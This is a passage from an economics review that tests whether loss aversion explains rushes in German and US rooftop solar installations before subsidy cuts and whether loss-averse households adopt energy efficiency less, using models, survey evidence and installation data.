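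Much of the difference seems to arise because most of the groups had faced different gambles, so the models had to extrapolate. In a subset of 30 groups who had answered nearly the same 27 questions, the likely errors were about equal. Prospect theory therefore seems to capture something about how people respond to gambles that were not used to fit the model. This supports Klein and Deissenroth's decision to start from a theory instead of fitting a flexible curve to the German data.

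The study does not support their value of λ, because its version of prospect theory has exponents for gains and losses and a probability weighting function, but no λ. Predicting a new gamble from an old one is also a much smaller extrapolation than predicting a national total of solar installations from a student's bet.

Chapman and colleagues find that their measure of attitudes to gains and losses predicts behavior outside the survey better than measures of risk aversion do. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks. This suggests that a survey could identify which homeowners are more sensitive to losses. But the German formula requires the right multiplier for a change in the return on solar, which neither a ranking of homeowners nor a correlation with stockholding provides.

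Harrison and Swarthout are more skeptical about loss aversion. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each between gambles, with real money at stake. In the gambles that involved losses, the students first received some money and could then lose part of it. Most of them behaved as if they considered only how much money they would end up with. The model that best described the choices changes the weights on probabilities but has no loss aversion.

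A household that thinks this way would still have a reason to buy before a tariff cut, because it would end up with more money, but it would not weigh the loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. However, prospect theory did better when the students had earned the initial money themselves. Solar buyers mostly spend money they have earned, so the experiment may understate how much they mind losing it.

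### What a correlation of 0.85 can hide

Before testing the parameters more thoroughly, a researcher needs a better score than the correlation, which ignores errors in the overall level of the predictions and in the size of their swings. The mean squared error includes both:

mean squared error = (m − o)² + (sₘ − sₒ)² + 2sₘsₒ(1 − r)

Here m and o are the averages of the modelled and observed numbers, sₘ and sₒ are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. Klein and Deissenroth chose k to match the total number of installations, so the first term is zero for the period they studied. It would not be zero in a forecast if k had changed.

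Suppose the correlation (r) between modelled and observed monthly installations is 0.85. If the modelled swings are the right size, the root mean squared error is 55% of the standard deviation of observed monthly installations. If the swings are twice the right size, it is 126%. A model with a correlation of 0.85 can therefore do worse than predicting the average every month, which would give an error of 100%.

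A score that ignores the size of the swings will understate the model's sensitivity to λ in particular, because λ mostly determines how large they are.

### Changing several numbers together

Varying one parameter at a time can miss combinations of parameter values that give the same result. The peak before the two-point cut is 79% above the usual level with κ = 20 and λ = 2.25, with κ = 10 and λ = 3.7, and with κ = 30 and λ = 1.8. Someone who looked only at the peaks could not choose between these pairs. The gradual rise and fall of installations could help, because κ also determines how strongly installations respond to a lasting change in the return.

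A more complete method is to draw all the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges, run the model thousands of times, and work out how much of the variance in the result comes from each number. The first-order index of a number is the share of the variance that it causes on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, such as the height of a peak, and Xᵢ is one of the uncertain numbers. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ is fixed and the others vary. A second measure, the total index, also includes the effects that Xᵢ has in combination with other numbers.

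We can work out a simple case by hand. If α = 1 and the cut is always the same size, the number of extra installations is proportional to ω × λ. Suppose λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2.5, and ω anywhere between 0 and 2. About 80% of the variance in extra installations then comes from ω alone, 15% from λ alone and 5% from their interaction. If ω ranges only from 0.5 to 1.5, the shares are 56%, 41% and 3%.

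The result of the sensitivity check depends on the range chosen for each parameter, and there is no evidence on which to base a range for ω. Hundreds of studies have measured λ, but apparently none has measured ω, the weight a household gives to a change in the return on solar compared with the return itself. If ω is varied over the wider range, measuring it would be more valuable than measuring λ again.

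### Testing whether the data can identify λ

The next step is to test the fitting method on simulated data. A researcher could take the real German tariffs, prices and bond yields, set λ to 1 and ω to 2.25, and use the formula to generate monthly installations with some random noise. They would then estimate λ and ω from the simulated installations and repeat the process several hundred times with new noise. If the estimates of λ ranged from 0.5 to 4, the researcher could not expect a more precise estimate from the real data. The earlier comparison suggests that the method would recover the product of λ and ω fairly well, but not the two separately.

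A likelihood profile on the real data shows how well the model can fit at each value of λ. The researcher fixes λ at 0.5, finds the values of the other parameters that make the data most probable, and records the logarithm of that probability. They repeat this for λ = 0.6, 0.7 and so on. The values of λ whose log probability is within about 1.9 of the highest form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

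It would be useful to calculate the profile twice, once with ω fixed at 1 and once with ω free. If the profile has a sharp peak when ω is fixed but is almost flat when ω is free, the apparent precision about λ comes from assuming that ω is 1.

A likelihood also requires an assumption about random errors, which is a problem when the German formula predicts zero installations. The Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, assigns zero probability to any purchase in a month when the model predicts none, so a single purchase after a large tariff cut would rule out the model. The researcher would have to set a minimum predicted number of installations, let λ vary among households, or use a different error distribution.

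Klein and Deissenroth report a correlation of 0.85 with a p-value below 0.001. The usual calculation of the p-value treats every month as independent evidence, but the nine years contained only a few large rushes, and one unusual year could change the result considerably. Resampling whole blocks of months estimates the uncertainty better. The researcher first calculates the modelled number for every month of the real record, because the formula needs the months on either side. They then draw random blocks of 12 consecutive months, keeping each modelled number with its observed one, until they have nine years' worth. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the model's error depends on which years are in the sample.

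### Forecasting without hindsight

In a rolling forecast, the researcher pretends to be at the end of 2009, estimates k from the data up to then, and predicts each month of 2010. They then move to the end of 2010 and predict 2011, and so on. They should use only the tariffs that were already law and the prices and bond yields known at the time. For 2011, they would have to decide how to treat the possible July tariff cut.

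Rolling forecasts would also show whether k drifts over time. Klein and Deissenroth suggest studying this, and how k varies between places. Their installation records include the German state where each system is located, so estimating k separately for each of the 16 states would show whether it differs widely between them. These estimates would not be 16 independent tests of the formula, because all the states had the same tariff cuts on the same dates.

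This test should compare at least three versions of the model. The first has no change terms (ω = 0), the second has α = λ = 1 and a fitted ω, and the third has the laboratory values of α and λ and a fitted ω. If the second beats the first, households respond to changes in the return. There is a reason to include the prospect theory values only if the third then beats the second. Klein and Deissenroth compare their model with profitability alone, which cannot separate these two claims.

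The researcher should score forecasts of monthly and yearly totals separately. The change terms nearly cancel over time, so all three versions will predict similar yearly totals, and a good yearly forecast would not be evidence for loss aversion.

Most of the data for these tests are public, including the installation records, tariffs and bond yields, but the system prices came from a commercial dataset. Anyone without access to it would need another price series, which would also show how much the results depend on the choice of price data.

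Because Klein and Deissenroth knew the German record when they wrote the formula, the cleanest test is another country. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* offers a way to work out how much such tests can tell us. A researcher fits the model in each country, uses it to predict every other country, and finds the error that 95% of these predictions stay below. If the countries are like random draws from one population, the error in a new country will stay below that limit with a probability of at least

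0.95 × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of countries already studied. With ten countries, the guarantee is 78%. With Germany and the one further case that Klein and Deissenroth asked for, it is only 32%.

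## Other explanations for the rush before a subsidy cut

A household that weighs gains and losses equally still has a good reason to buy solar panels before a subsidy cut, because the panels will cost more afterwards. Klein and Deissenroth explain the rush by giving losses extra weight, but investment economists can explain it as a choice between buying now and buying later. Installers also affect the monthly counts, since they decide how quickly to do the work and have their own reasons to care about a deadline.

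### Buying now or waiting

Suppose a solar system costs €12,000, of which the government pays €2,000, and earns €1,500 a year for 20 years. The household discounts future income at 8% a year, close to the 8.7% estimated for German homeowners in *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025). The income is worth €14,727 today, and buying now has an NPV of €4,727.

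A household that asked only whether the NPV was positive would buy. But suppose the price of the system falls by €50 a month. By waiting a month, the household saves €50 and loses about €30, because everything the panels earn comes a month later. Waiting is therefore worth about €20. The cost of delay grows with the NPV, and the household should stop waiting when

monthly fall in price = monthly discount rate × NPV

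At 8% a year, or 0.64% a month, it reaches this point after 61 months. Now suppose the government announces that the €2,000 grant will end next month.

| Plan | NPV at purchase | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now, with the grant | €4,727 | €4,727 |
| Wait 61 months, if the grant continues | €7,777 | €5,259 |
| Wait 101 months, if the grant ends next month | €7,777 | €4,069 |

A household with no loss aversion (λ = 1) does best to wait about five years if the grant continues, but to buy now if it ends next month. Any cut of more than about €830 would have the same effect. If the deadline were six months away, the household would buy in the last of those months, because each month of waiting until then is still worth about €20. The peak therefore comes in the same month as in the German formula.

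Von Ditfurth and Rausch fit a model of this kind to German solar installations under 15 kW, without batteries, from 2012 to 2021. Each household compares buying now with waiting, as in the Flemish study and in Souyris and colleagues' model of Austin. German installations spiked in July 2012, which von Ditfurth and Rausch attribute to households buying earlier ahead of a large tariff cut. Their model does not include loss aversion, and they do not test whether adding it would improve the fit.

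They also estimate a version in which households cannot wait, which gives an implicit discount rate of 12.8% instead of 8.7%. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction we would expect if some households were waiting for a cheaper system.

### Waiting for more information

In the example, prices fall on a known schedule. A real household doesn't know what panels or electricity will cost, but it can find out by waiting. Economists call the value of being able to wait an option value. *Adoption of residential solar power under uncertainty* (Bauner and Crago, 2015) estimates that, because of this value, a Massachusetts household should buy solar only once the discounted benefits exceed the cost by 60%. Without subsidies, the median household would buy eight years later under this rule than if it bought as soon as benefits equaled costs.

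Bauner and Crago (2013), a working version with the same title, gives the mathematics. The household buys when the discounted benefits reach h times the cost, where

h = b / (b − 1)

and b is the positive solution of

½(σ_V² + σ_I²) · b(b − 1) + (g_V − g_I) · b − (r − g_I) = 0

Here g_V and g_I are the yearly growth rates of the benefits and the cost, σ_V² and σ_I² measure how unpredictable each one is, and r is the discount rate. If nothing is uncertain and the benefits stay constant, the rule reduces to

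h = 1 + g / r

where g is the rate at which the cost falls. In the working version, costs fall by about 4% a year and the discount rate is 5%, so h is 1 + 0.04/0.05 = 1.8. That is also the figure Bauner and Crago report there with uncertainty included. Most of the waiting in their model therefore seems to come from falling prices, with uncertainty adding little.

Uncertainty matters more when the household compares different kinds of subsidy. Massachusetts offered both rebates on the purchase price and certificates for the electricity produced. The price of the certificates fell from as much as $570 to $200 per megawatt-hour in 2012. In the working version, a household that ignores option value buys sooner with $500 certificates alone than with the rebate alone. A household that considers option value buys after about 12 years with the rebate and 14 with the certificates, because it waits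 to see what happens to the certificate price.

Households can also be unsure about the subsidy itself. Bauner and Crago cite Murat Isik's 2004 study of Illinois farmers, which finds that they invest sooner if they expect a subsidy to end and later if they think one might be introduced. *When the carrot goes bad* estimates that rebate applications fell by 67% when a California utility's solar rebate fund temporarily ran out. Households had a reason to wait for the money to come back, but the German formula also predicts a slump after an offer gets worse, so this drop does not favor either explanation.

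The same reasoning applies to heating. In *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption*, Britto, Oliveira and Kleinebrahm (2026) find that the best time for a household to pay for an energy retrofit depends on its wealth. Two families in identical houses could sensibly renovate years apart, so one value of h is unlikely to fit every household.

### How installers can create a peak

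Monthly installations can peak before a subsidy cut even if the same number of households sign up every month. Suppose 1,000 households sign a contract at the start of each month and installers normally finish the job in the third month. If the installers rush to finish every open job before the deadline, they complete 3,000 systems in the last month before it and none in the two months after. Grau's simulation of the German market relies on a similar speed-up.

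To rule this out, a researcher needs to know when households signed up. *Getting Green with Solar Subsidies* (Hughes and Podolefsky, 2015) uses a date close to this, the day a household applied for California's solar rebate, which the state cut in steps from $2.50 per watt in 2007 to $0.20 or $0.25 in 2012. An application locked in the current rate and gave the household 12 months to install the panels, so a shortage of installers should have delayed applications much less than installations. Applications still rose sharply in the weeks before each cut, which faster work by installers cannot explain.

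The rebate was cut whenever installed capacity reached a preset limit, so nobody knew the exact dates in advance, but an official website showed how much capacity remained at each rate. Reeves and Rai (2018), in *Strike while the rebate is hot*, surveyed 194 households that had bought shortly before or after one of eight cuts, to compare how buyers who got the higher rebate and those who just missed it had made their decisions. Unlike application counts, surveys like this can show whether the buyer or the installer was watching the deadline.

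Installers can also persuade customers to delay purchases. In October 2008, the US Congress removed a $2,000 limit on the federal tax credit for home solar, effective January 1, 2009. According to Greentech Media's *Tax Credits Cause Residential-Solar Slowdown?*, this raised the credit on a $30,000 system from $2,000 to $9,000, and one installer told customers to wait until the new year. A customer who follows such advice may not feel strongly about gains or losses.

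### Tests that could separate the explanations

In the German formula, an announced cut brings forward 2.25 times as many purchases as an equal rise delays. In a waiting model without loss aversion, the two numbers are equal. Someone could therefore try to measure λ by comparing them.

Purchases before a subsidy rise can fall only to zero, while purchases before a cut can triple or more, so a cut may seem to have a larger effect even if nobody is loss averse. In the waiting model, this problem disappears if we measure the response as the Flemish study does, by the logarithm of the ratio of this month's buyers to next month's.

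Von Ditfurth and Rausch estimate that a €1,000 change in price shifts this logarithm by about 0.47. An announced €2,000 cut then gives 2.6 times as many buyers this month as next month, and an equal rise reverses the ratio. If losses weighed more than gains, the logarithm would move further for the cut than for the rise. The 2.6 is very uncertain because the standard error is about half the estimate of 0.47. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a ratio of nearly 7.

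The 2008 change to the US tax credit offered a rare but poor chance to study a large rise announced in advance. Berkeley Lab's *Shaking Up the Residential PV Market* notes that the higher credit applied to systems placed in service from January 1, 2009. According to Greentech Media, the installer Akeena Solar said its customers were installing their panels and waiting only to connect them. They could get the larger credit without delaying the purchase, so a small dip in sales before the rise would not have been evidence that gains matter less than losses.

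A second test is how far ahead households react. The German formula covers only one month ahead. In the waiting example, even a €500 cut would bring forward purchases planned for up to four years later, and a €2,000 cut would bring forward those planned for up to about seven years later. This is because a household near its best date gains very little from waiting for it, so a small penalty is enough to change its plan.

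Hughes and Podolefsky think Californians moved their rebate applications by only a few weeks. They measured the effect of the rebate after leaving out the weeks on either side of each cut. If many households had brought their purchases forward by months, the measured effect should have shrunk as they left out more weeks. It was similar whether they left out none, two, four or twelve weeks on each side. With eight weeks left out, it was about 30% smaller, but that difference could be due to chance.

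This counts against the idea that households plan their solar purchases years in advance. Hughes and Podolefsky suggest that people start considering solar and only then look for the best deal, which may mean signing a few weeks early. For example, a family that needs a new roof this spring might hurry to meet a June deadline that its neighbors never hear about. This explanation requires neither loss aversion nor planning years ahead, and it seems more realistic than either.

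The slump after the deadline provides a third test. In the German formula, it lasts one month, however large the cut. In the waiting model, a larger cut leads households to bring forward purchases from further in the future, so the slump should last longer and the monthly drop should be smaller relative to the total purchases lost. A long slump would be evidence against the formula's one-month step, but a version with a longer step could still be right about loss aversion.

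Deadlines also affect how early people sign. In the example, waiting one more month is worth €20, but a household that misses the grant loses about €680. It should sign early if waiting would add more than about 3 percentage points to its risk of missing the deadline. A loss-averse household would accept even less risk. A researcher would need to know how likely each household thought a delay was before estimating λ from signing dates.

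The cleanest test would keep the prices the same and change only how they are described. An installer could tell one random group of customers that a system costs €10,000 now and will cost €12,000 next month, and tell another group that it costs €12,000, with a €2,000 discount for buying this month. A household that only compares the prices on the two dates should respond the same way to both offers. A loss-averse household might respond more strongly to the first, because waiting sounds like a loss rather than a missed bonus.

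### The end of the US tax credit

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a law that ended the 30% federal tax credit for home solar systems that owners bought and had installed after December 31, giving households just under six months to act. pv magazine's *Expiring US tax credit drives record solar demand in H2 2025* reports data from EnergySage, an online marketplace for solar installers. The average system there was 11.8 kW and the median price was $2.49 per watt. A system of that size at that price cost about $29,400, so the credit was worth about $8,800.

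The number of homeowners working with installers on EnergySage rose by 205% in the second half of 2025. Most installers said they had filled their capacity for the year by October. The typical payback time on the site then rose from 7.4 years in the third quarter to 10.4 in the fourth. Losing a 30% credit would lengthen a 7.4-year payback to 10.6 years (7.4 / 0.7), so most of the later quotes probably assumed that the household would miss the December deadline. For many buyers, the effective deadline seems to have been in October.

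Some buyers also accepted a simpler system. The share who added a battery fell from 41% to 38%. Interest in batteries remained steady, so EnergySage attributes the drop to the rush. Installers used whichever panels they could get.

Not every installer welcomed the rush. In WHYY's *Residential solar installers face a rush before end-of-year tax credit deadline*, the founder of a Philadelphia company says that its sales staff had never been busier, but that it was hiring people it would have to lay off in January. He would have preferred the work to be spread out. Installers like this one seem unlikely to have created the rush merely to increase their sales, although others may well have advertised the deadline.

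National installation figures changed much less than EnergySage's. The Solar Energy Industries Association's (SEIA) *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* reports 4,647 MW of new home solar in 2025, 2% less than in 2024. Installations averaged 1,115 MW a quarter over the first three quarters and rose to 1,301 MW in the fourth, the most since 2023, but many installers could not meet demand. SEIA says there was too little time after the law passed to expand sales and installation.

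SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026) reported 1,179 MW for the first quarter of 2026, down 15% from the previous quarter but up 6% from a year earlier. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) reported 995 MW for the second quarter, down 10% from the previous quarter and 12% from a year earlier. These percentages imply that SEIA had revised its earlier figures.

| Quarter | First reported | Implied by the next report | Latest figure compared with 1,115 MW |
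|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1,301 MW | About 1,387 MW | +24% |
| Q1 2026 | 1,179 MW | About 1,106 MW | −1% |
| Q2 2026 | 995 MW | None yet | −11% |

Based on the revised figures, installations fell by about 20% after the deadline, not the 15% SEIA first reported. SEIA's latest published data cover the second quarter of 2026.

The drop still looks small for a subsidy worth $8,800, partly because SEIA counts systems when they are connected to the grid. Homeowners only had to have their panels installed by the end of the year, so some systems in the first-quarter total were already on the roof in December. Permits, which come before installation, suggest that the market was weaker than the connections imply. In the first half of 2026, installations rose by 8% from a year earlier in California while permits fell by 25%. In Illinois, installations rose by 38% and permits fell by 20%.

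The law also kept a credit for systems that a company owns and leases to the household, and companies that started early enough can claim it until 2030. A household that missed the deadline could therefore still benefit from a credit by leasing, if the company passed on some of the saving.

### Comparing the US figures with the models

We can put the US numbers into the German formula as an illustration, not a fitted test. With a 20-year system life, payback times of 7.4 and 10.4 years correspond to IRRs of about 12.1% and 7.2%. We assume that government bonds yield 4% and nothing else changes. The table gives the formula's results by quarter, compared with the level before the rush. The last column assumes that half of all systems are leased and unaffected by the deadline.

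| Quarter | SEIA's latest figures | German formula | German formula, half leased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +24% | +41% | +20% |
| Q1 2026 | −1% | −75% | −38% |
| Q2 2026 | −11% | −63% | −31% |

With half the market leased, the formula's prediction is close to the fourth-quarter peak. But installers were fully booked, so their capacity limited the peak, and household demand could have been far higher. The match therefore doesn't support λ = 2.25.

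The formula predicts too deep a slump. Late connections explain some of the difference because they move systems from the fourth quarter to the first, but they do not change the total for the two quarters. That total was 12% above the earlier level, whereas the formula, assuming half the market is leased, predicts 9% below it. The rush may have included purchases that would otherwise have been made after March, as the waiting model predicts, or the deadline may have led people to buy solar who otherwise would not have. American households may also respond less to returns than the formula assumes.

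The waiting model does no better if we take its numbers literally. If we use von Ditfurth and Rausch's estimate of how buyers respond to price, and treat dollars as euros, losing $8,800 would mean about 65 times as many buyers in December as in January. They based that estimate mostly on much smaller monthly changes, so we have little reason to expect it to hold for a change this large.

Installers were fully booked by October, so many households must have signed at least two months before the deadline. The German formula's one-month horizon does not allow for signing that early. But any household that knew about the queues and wanted the $8,800 would have signed early, whether or not it was loss-averse.

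SEIA expects the slump to deepen, with 1,600 MW installed in the second half of 2026, which per quarter is about 28% below the earlier level. A decline that lasts a year would fit a rush that brought forward purchases that would otherwise have happened much later. It would also fit a market in which buying solar is permanently less attractive. With half the market leased, the German formula gives a long-run level that is 31% lower. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to see whether installations recover without a better offer. SEIA forecasts growth from 2027, but attributes it to leasing and rising electricity prices, which would improve the offer.

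The solar industry had other problems in 2026. SEIA reports that installers struggled to switch from sales to leases, investors to finance leases were scarce, and homeowners worried about their finances. The second-largest national installer went bankrupt. Gearino (2026), in *Rooftop Solar Is Having a Rough One*, blames new tariffs along with the lost credit. A researcher who attributed the whole slump to the deadline would overestimate how many purchases households had moved forward to beat it.

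Comparing bought systems with leased ones, which faced the same economy but kept their credit, could help control for the economy. But it would exaggerate the rush if some households that would have leased bought instead while the credit lasted, because each would count twice, once as an extra purchase and once as a missing lease. This may have happened in late 2025. In Issokson, *US distributed solar installers, developers and equipment suppliers navigate unprecedented change*, the market share of Sunrun, which mainly leases systems, falls from 15.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 10.8% in the fourth. The whole market did not grow nearly enough to account for that, so Sunrun's own installations probably fell by 10–20%.

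A proper test would need monthly contract dates for both kinds of system, including contracts that customers later cancelled. Researchers could then combine the monthly counts, so that switching between systems doesn't affect the total. They could follow that total for several years to see how long sales stay lower because some customers bought early.

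## Whether loss-averse households adopt less: surveys and simulations

In the German formula, loss aversion makes households hurry to buy before a tariff cut. Other researchers treat the purchase price as the loss, so they expect loss aversion to make households buy less. The household is certain to spend the money, while the savings come later and may be smaller than promised, so a higher λ should make it more reluctant to buy. Researchers have tested this prediction on individual households by measuring people's loss aversion and asking what they have bought.

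### The purchase price as a loss

A simple version of the argument comes from Heutel (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Energy Efficiency*. A household chooses how much energy efficiency e to buy, at a certain cost c(e). With probability p it saves b(e), and otherwise it saves nothing. It picks the e with the highest value of

w(1 − p) · v(−c(e)) + w(p) · v(b(e) − c(e))

where v is prospect theory's value function and w the probability weighting function. The first term is the bad outcome, in which the household has paid for nothing. λ multiplies only this term, and Heutel shows that the best choice of e falls as λ rises.

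Suppose a water heater costs €1,000 more than the standard one and saves €2,000 in today's money if it works as promised. The household ends up €1,000 ahead or €1,000 behind. Without probability weighting, it should buy if

p / (1 − p) > λ

The middle column of the table gives the probability of success that this household needs. The last column gives the probability for a household that keeps the payment and the savings in separate mental accounts, so the €1,000 is a loss even when the heater works. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's curvature of 0.88.

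| λ | Subtracts the cost from the savings | Keeps them separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 1.6 | 62% | 87% |
| 2.25 | 69% | Never buys |
| 3.5 | 78% | Never buys |

Heutel describes the cost as a certain loss, but the formula subtracts it from any savings. λ then matters only if the household thinks it may lose money. A German family with a tariff guaranteed for 20 years has little reason to expect a loss, so its λ should hardly affect whether it buys solar panels. If households instead count the cost and the savings separately, λ matters even when the savings are certain. At λ = 2.25, the savings would have to be about 2.5 times the cost for a household to invest.

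Probability weighting complicates the prediction. With the average weighting that Heutel measured, households treat a 75% chance as 67% and a 25% chance as 28%. A household with a 75% chance of success would then buy only if its λ were below 2.4 instead of 3. Heutel points out that two households can therefore choose the same amount of efficiency, one because it dislikes losses and the other because it gives too much weight to the chance of failure, so researchers cannot identify the reason from purchases alone.

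Older studies suggest that buyers react more strongly to the upfront price than to later savings. According to *The behavioural aspect of green technology investments*, Jaffe and Stavins found in 1994 that investment in insulation was three times as sensitive to upfront subsidies as to energy prices. Hassett and Metcalf found a ratio of eight between tax credits and electricity prices, while Anderson and Newell found that manufacturing firms were only 40% more sensitive to upfront cost than to annual savings. Figures this far apart are hard to attribute to a single λ. Impatience or doubts about future energy prices would also make people respond more to the upfront price, so researchers need a separate measure of each person's λ.

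### Heutel's survey of American households

Heutel obtained such a measure from an online survey of 2,045 American adults, who chose between pairs of gambles in three lists. Only the last list contained possible losses. In one of its rows, the first gamble was an even chance of winning $1 or losing $4, and the second was an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. Heutel calculated each person's λ from the row at which they switched gambles in this list and their answers to the first two. Half the respondents, chosen at random, received money for one of their choices, but only from the lists without losses, so the choices about losses used to calculate λ were hypothetical for everyone.

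The mean λ was 3.51 and the median 1.61. In any given list, about half of the respondents never switched, and Heutel had to assign them the highest or lowest value that the list allowed. The mean depends heavily on these assigned values. If the value function is a straight line, choosing switching rows at random would give an average λ of roughly 3.5, so the high mean is weak evidence that the respondents were unusually loss averse. The survey can still show whether people with a higher measured λ behave differently from those with a lower one.

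Heutel estimated how λ relates to ten energy outcomes, controlling for age, income, education and other personal characteristics. Seven of the ten coefficients were negative, as the theory predicts, two were zero to three decimal places and one was slightly positive. Three of the negative coefficients were statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Outcome | Share of respondents | Difference when λ is one standard deviation higher |
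|---|---|---|
| Most light bulbs are efficient | 54% | −2.3 points |
| Has replaced the central air conditioner | 31% | −2.3 points |
| Has an alternative-fuel vehicle | 13% | −1.5 points |

The working paper's text describes these differences as increases in the probability of adoption, but the coefficients in its table are negative. For vehicles, the coefficient is −0.004 and the standard deviation of λ is 3.87, which gives a decrease of 1.5 percentage points.

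With ten outcomes, some results will look significant by chance. If λ had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of three or more significant results would be about 7%, or about 1% if we count only those in the predicted direction. These figures are only rough, because the outcomes come from the same people. Heutel notes that none of the three results remains significant after the strictest correction, which multiplies each p-value by ten. The whole pattern still seems unlikely to be due to chance.

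The outcomes are a bigger weakness. Heutel asked whether people had replaced their air conditioner, but the new one need not have been efficient. The alternative-fuel vehicles included "flex-fuel" cars, which can run on ordinary gasoline. Two other outcomes, having a thermostat and having air conditioning, are weak evidence of investment in efficiency.

The vehicle result is the most stable of the three. It remains when Heutel accounts for people's impatience, limits the sample to homeowners, or replaces the calculated λ with the row at which people switched. The results for light bulbs and air conditioners are no longer significant in the last test.

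Heutel also tried to measure loss aversion with a household appliance. Respondents imagined owning a 30-gallon water heater that cost $250 a year to run, and decided whether to swap it, at no charge, for a 60-gallon one that cost $300 a year. In another question, they owned the larger heater and could swap it for the smaller one. About 19% kept what they had both times, which Heutel counted as loss aversion.

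This measure had no relationship with λ from the gambles (p = 0.85). It also gave contradictory results for the energy outcomes. People who kept their heater both times were less likely to have made the changes an energy audit recommended, but more likely to have had an audit or replaced an air conditioner. Heutel suggests that two hypothetical questions may be too crude a test. That is possible, and some people may have kept the heater just to avoid the bother of replacing it. Still, energy modelers who use λ from gambles assume that it carries over to purchases like this one, and the survey's only direct check did not support that assumption.

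### Light bulbs, appliances and retrofits in Europe

A much larger survey followed in eight EU countries, including the UK, which was then a member. Schleich, Gassmann and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale test of the effects of time discounting, risk aversion*, questioned about 15,000 people who took part in their household's decisions on utilities, heating or appliances. Among other improvements on Heutel's survey, theirs asked about specific recent decisions, such as whether the last light bulb a person had bought was an LED, so an efficient refrigerator that came with the house did not count as a choice.

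The researchers told 54% of participants that they might receive money for one of their choices, including choices that involved losses. They drew 1% of this group, and 75 people received an average of €54. Anyone whose loss question came up first got an extra €100, from which the researchers subtracted any loss. As in Harrison and Swarthout's experiment, participants could therefore lose only money the researchers had given them. Participants who might be paid appeared less loss averse than those who answered hypothetically, so hypothetical questions may exaggerate λ.

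The mean λ was 3.4, well above the averages in the meta-analyses, and the list of gambles probably contributed again. Only the first of its seven rows could identify someone who minded losses less than gains. With a linear value function, people who switched at random rows would have an average λ of about 2.3.

The mean discount rate was 17.5% a year. This is close to the 15% that De Groote and Verboven inferred from Flemish solar purchases, but it comes from choices about receiving around €100 within a year. Schleich and colleagues acknowledge they have to assume that people who are impatient over such short periods are also impatient over the life of an investment.

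The next table shows how adoption differs when λ is one standard deviation higher. All estimates control for country and for attitudes to risk and time. The second set adds age, gender, income, education and household size. The third also adds features of the home, environmental attitudes, access to credit, and whether the household rents or expects to move.

| Decision | Adoption rate | Few controls | Personal characteristics added | All controls |
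|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bulb was an LED | 41% | −1.3 points* | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Last appliance was top-rated | 75% | −1.1 points* | −1.0* | −0.5 |
| Insulated or fitted new windows | 47% | −0.5 points | −0.3 | 0.0 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Schleich and colleagues find that more loss-averse people are slightly less likely to adopt LEDs and appliances, but the relationship shrinks as they add controls and is no longer statistically significant when all are included. Which estimate is best depends on why the controls matter. If richer people both buy more LEDs and answer questions about gambles differently, leaving out income makes loss aversion look more important than it is. But if loss aversion discourages people from borrowing or buying a home, controlling for credit and renting removes part of its real effect. The researchers call such variables "bad controls"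 and consider this a likely reason for the smaller estimates.

The result for retrofits is the most relevant to solar panels, because both are expensive changes to a building. Under the theory, a loss-averse household should hesitate most when it has the most to lose. Yet the relationship is weakest for retrofits, even with the fewest controls. The 95% confidence interval for retrofits is about −1.5 to +0.5 percentage points. An LED costs a few euros, so it is doubtful that the stronger result for light bulbs reflects fear of a financial loss.

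### How much adoption λ explains

Loss aversion explains very little of the variation between households in either survey. Heutel's three significant results each correspond to roughly 0.2% of it. In the European survey, the share is below 0.1% for all three decisions, even with few controls.

If the estimates with few controls are causal and the relationship is a straight line, eliminating loss aversion in Europe (lowering the mean λ from 3.4 to 1) would raise the share of LED buyers from 41% to just under 42%, and the share of households with a retrofit by 0.3 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, eliminating it in Heutel's survey would raise the share with an alternative-fuel vehicle from 12.6% to 13.6%.

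Other household characteristics matter far more than loss aversion. With all controls included, European renters were 28 percentage points less likely than owners to have made a retrofit. A one-standard-deviation improvement in access to credit was associated with 2.5 points more retrofits, while a one-standard-deviation change in λ had no measurable association with them.

These figures probably understate the effect of λ, because a few choices between gambles measure it imprecisely, and random measurement error makes relationships look weaker. If three-quarters of the variation in measured λ were noise, the true effect per unit of λ would be four times the estimate. Even then, removing loss aversion would add only about 3 points to LED purchases and 1 point to retrofits.

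A more serious objection is that people may react quite differently to losing €10,000 than to losing €100. The surveys cannot rule this out, and the researchers did not ask about rooftop solar. The weak results also do not show that households lack loss aversion, because a household that subtracts the cost from reasonably certain savings sees no loss, however large its λ. The surveys do count against the claim that differences in λ, as researchers measure it with gambles, explain much of which households adopt.

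### Simulations with loss-averse buyers

Loss aversion plays a much larger role in simulations. Heutel used the two-outcome model with a 75% probability that the savings arrive. He calculated how much efficiency a household would buy, and how large a subsidy would raise this to the best level for society, given the harm from energy use. A household that follows expected utility buys 90% of that level and needs a subsidy of 26% of the cost to reach it.

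| λ | Efficiency bought, as a share of the best level | Subsidy needed, as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 122% |
| 2 | 28% | 177% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 221% |

In the simulation, lowering the loss-aversion parameter λ from 2.5 to 1 quadruples the efficiency that the household buys. In Heutel's survey, the same difference in λ is associated with a difference of 0.9 percentage points in the likelihood of having mostly efficient light bulbs. The outcomes differ, but the contrast is large enough to raise doubts about the simulation. One reason for the contrast is that the simulation assumes a quarter of investments save nothing. Heutel chose the numbers to show how the model behaves and warns against reading them as policy advice, so a subsidy of 177% is not an estimate for any real product.

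*The behavioural aspect of green technology investments* uses separate accounts instead. It concerns firms that consider efficient electric motors, with costs and savings from energy audits of American manufacturers. A firm with loss-averse managers invests only if

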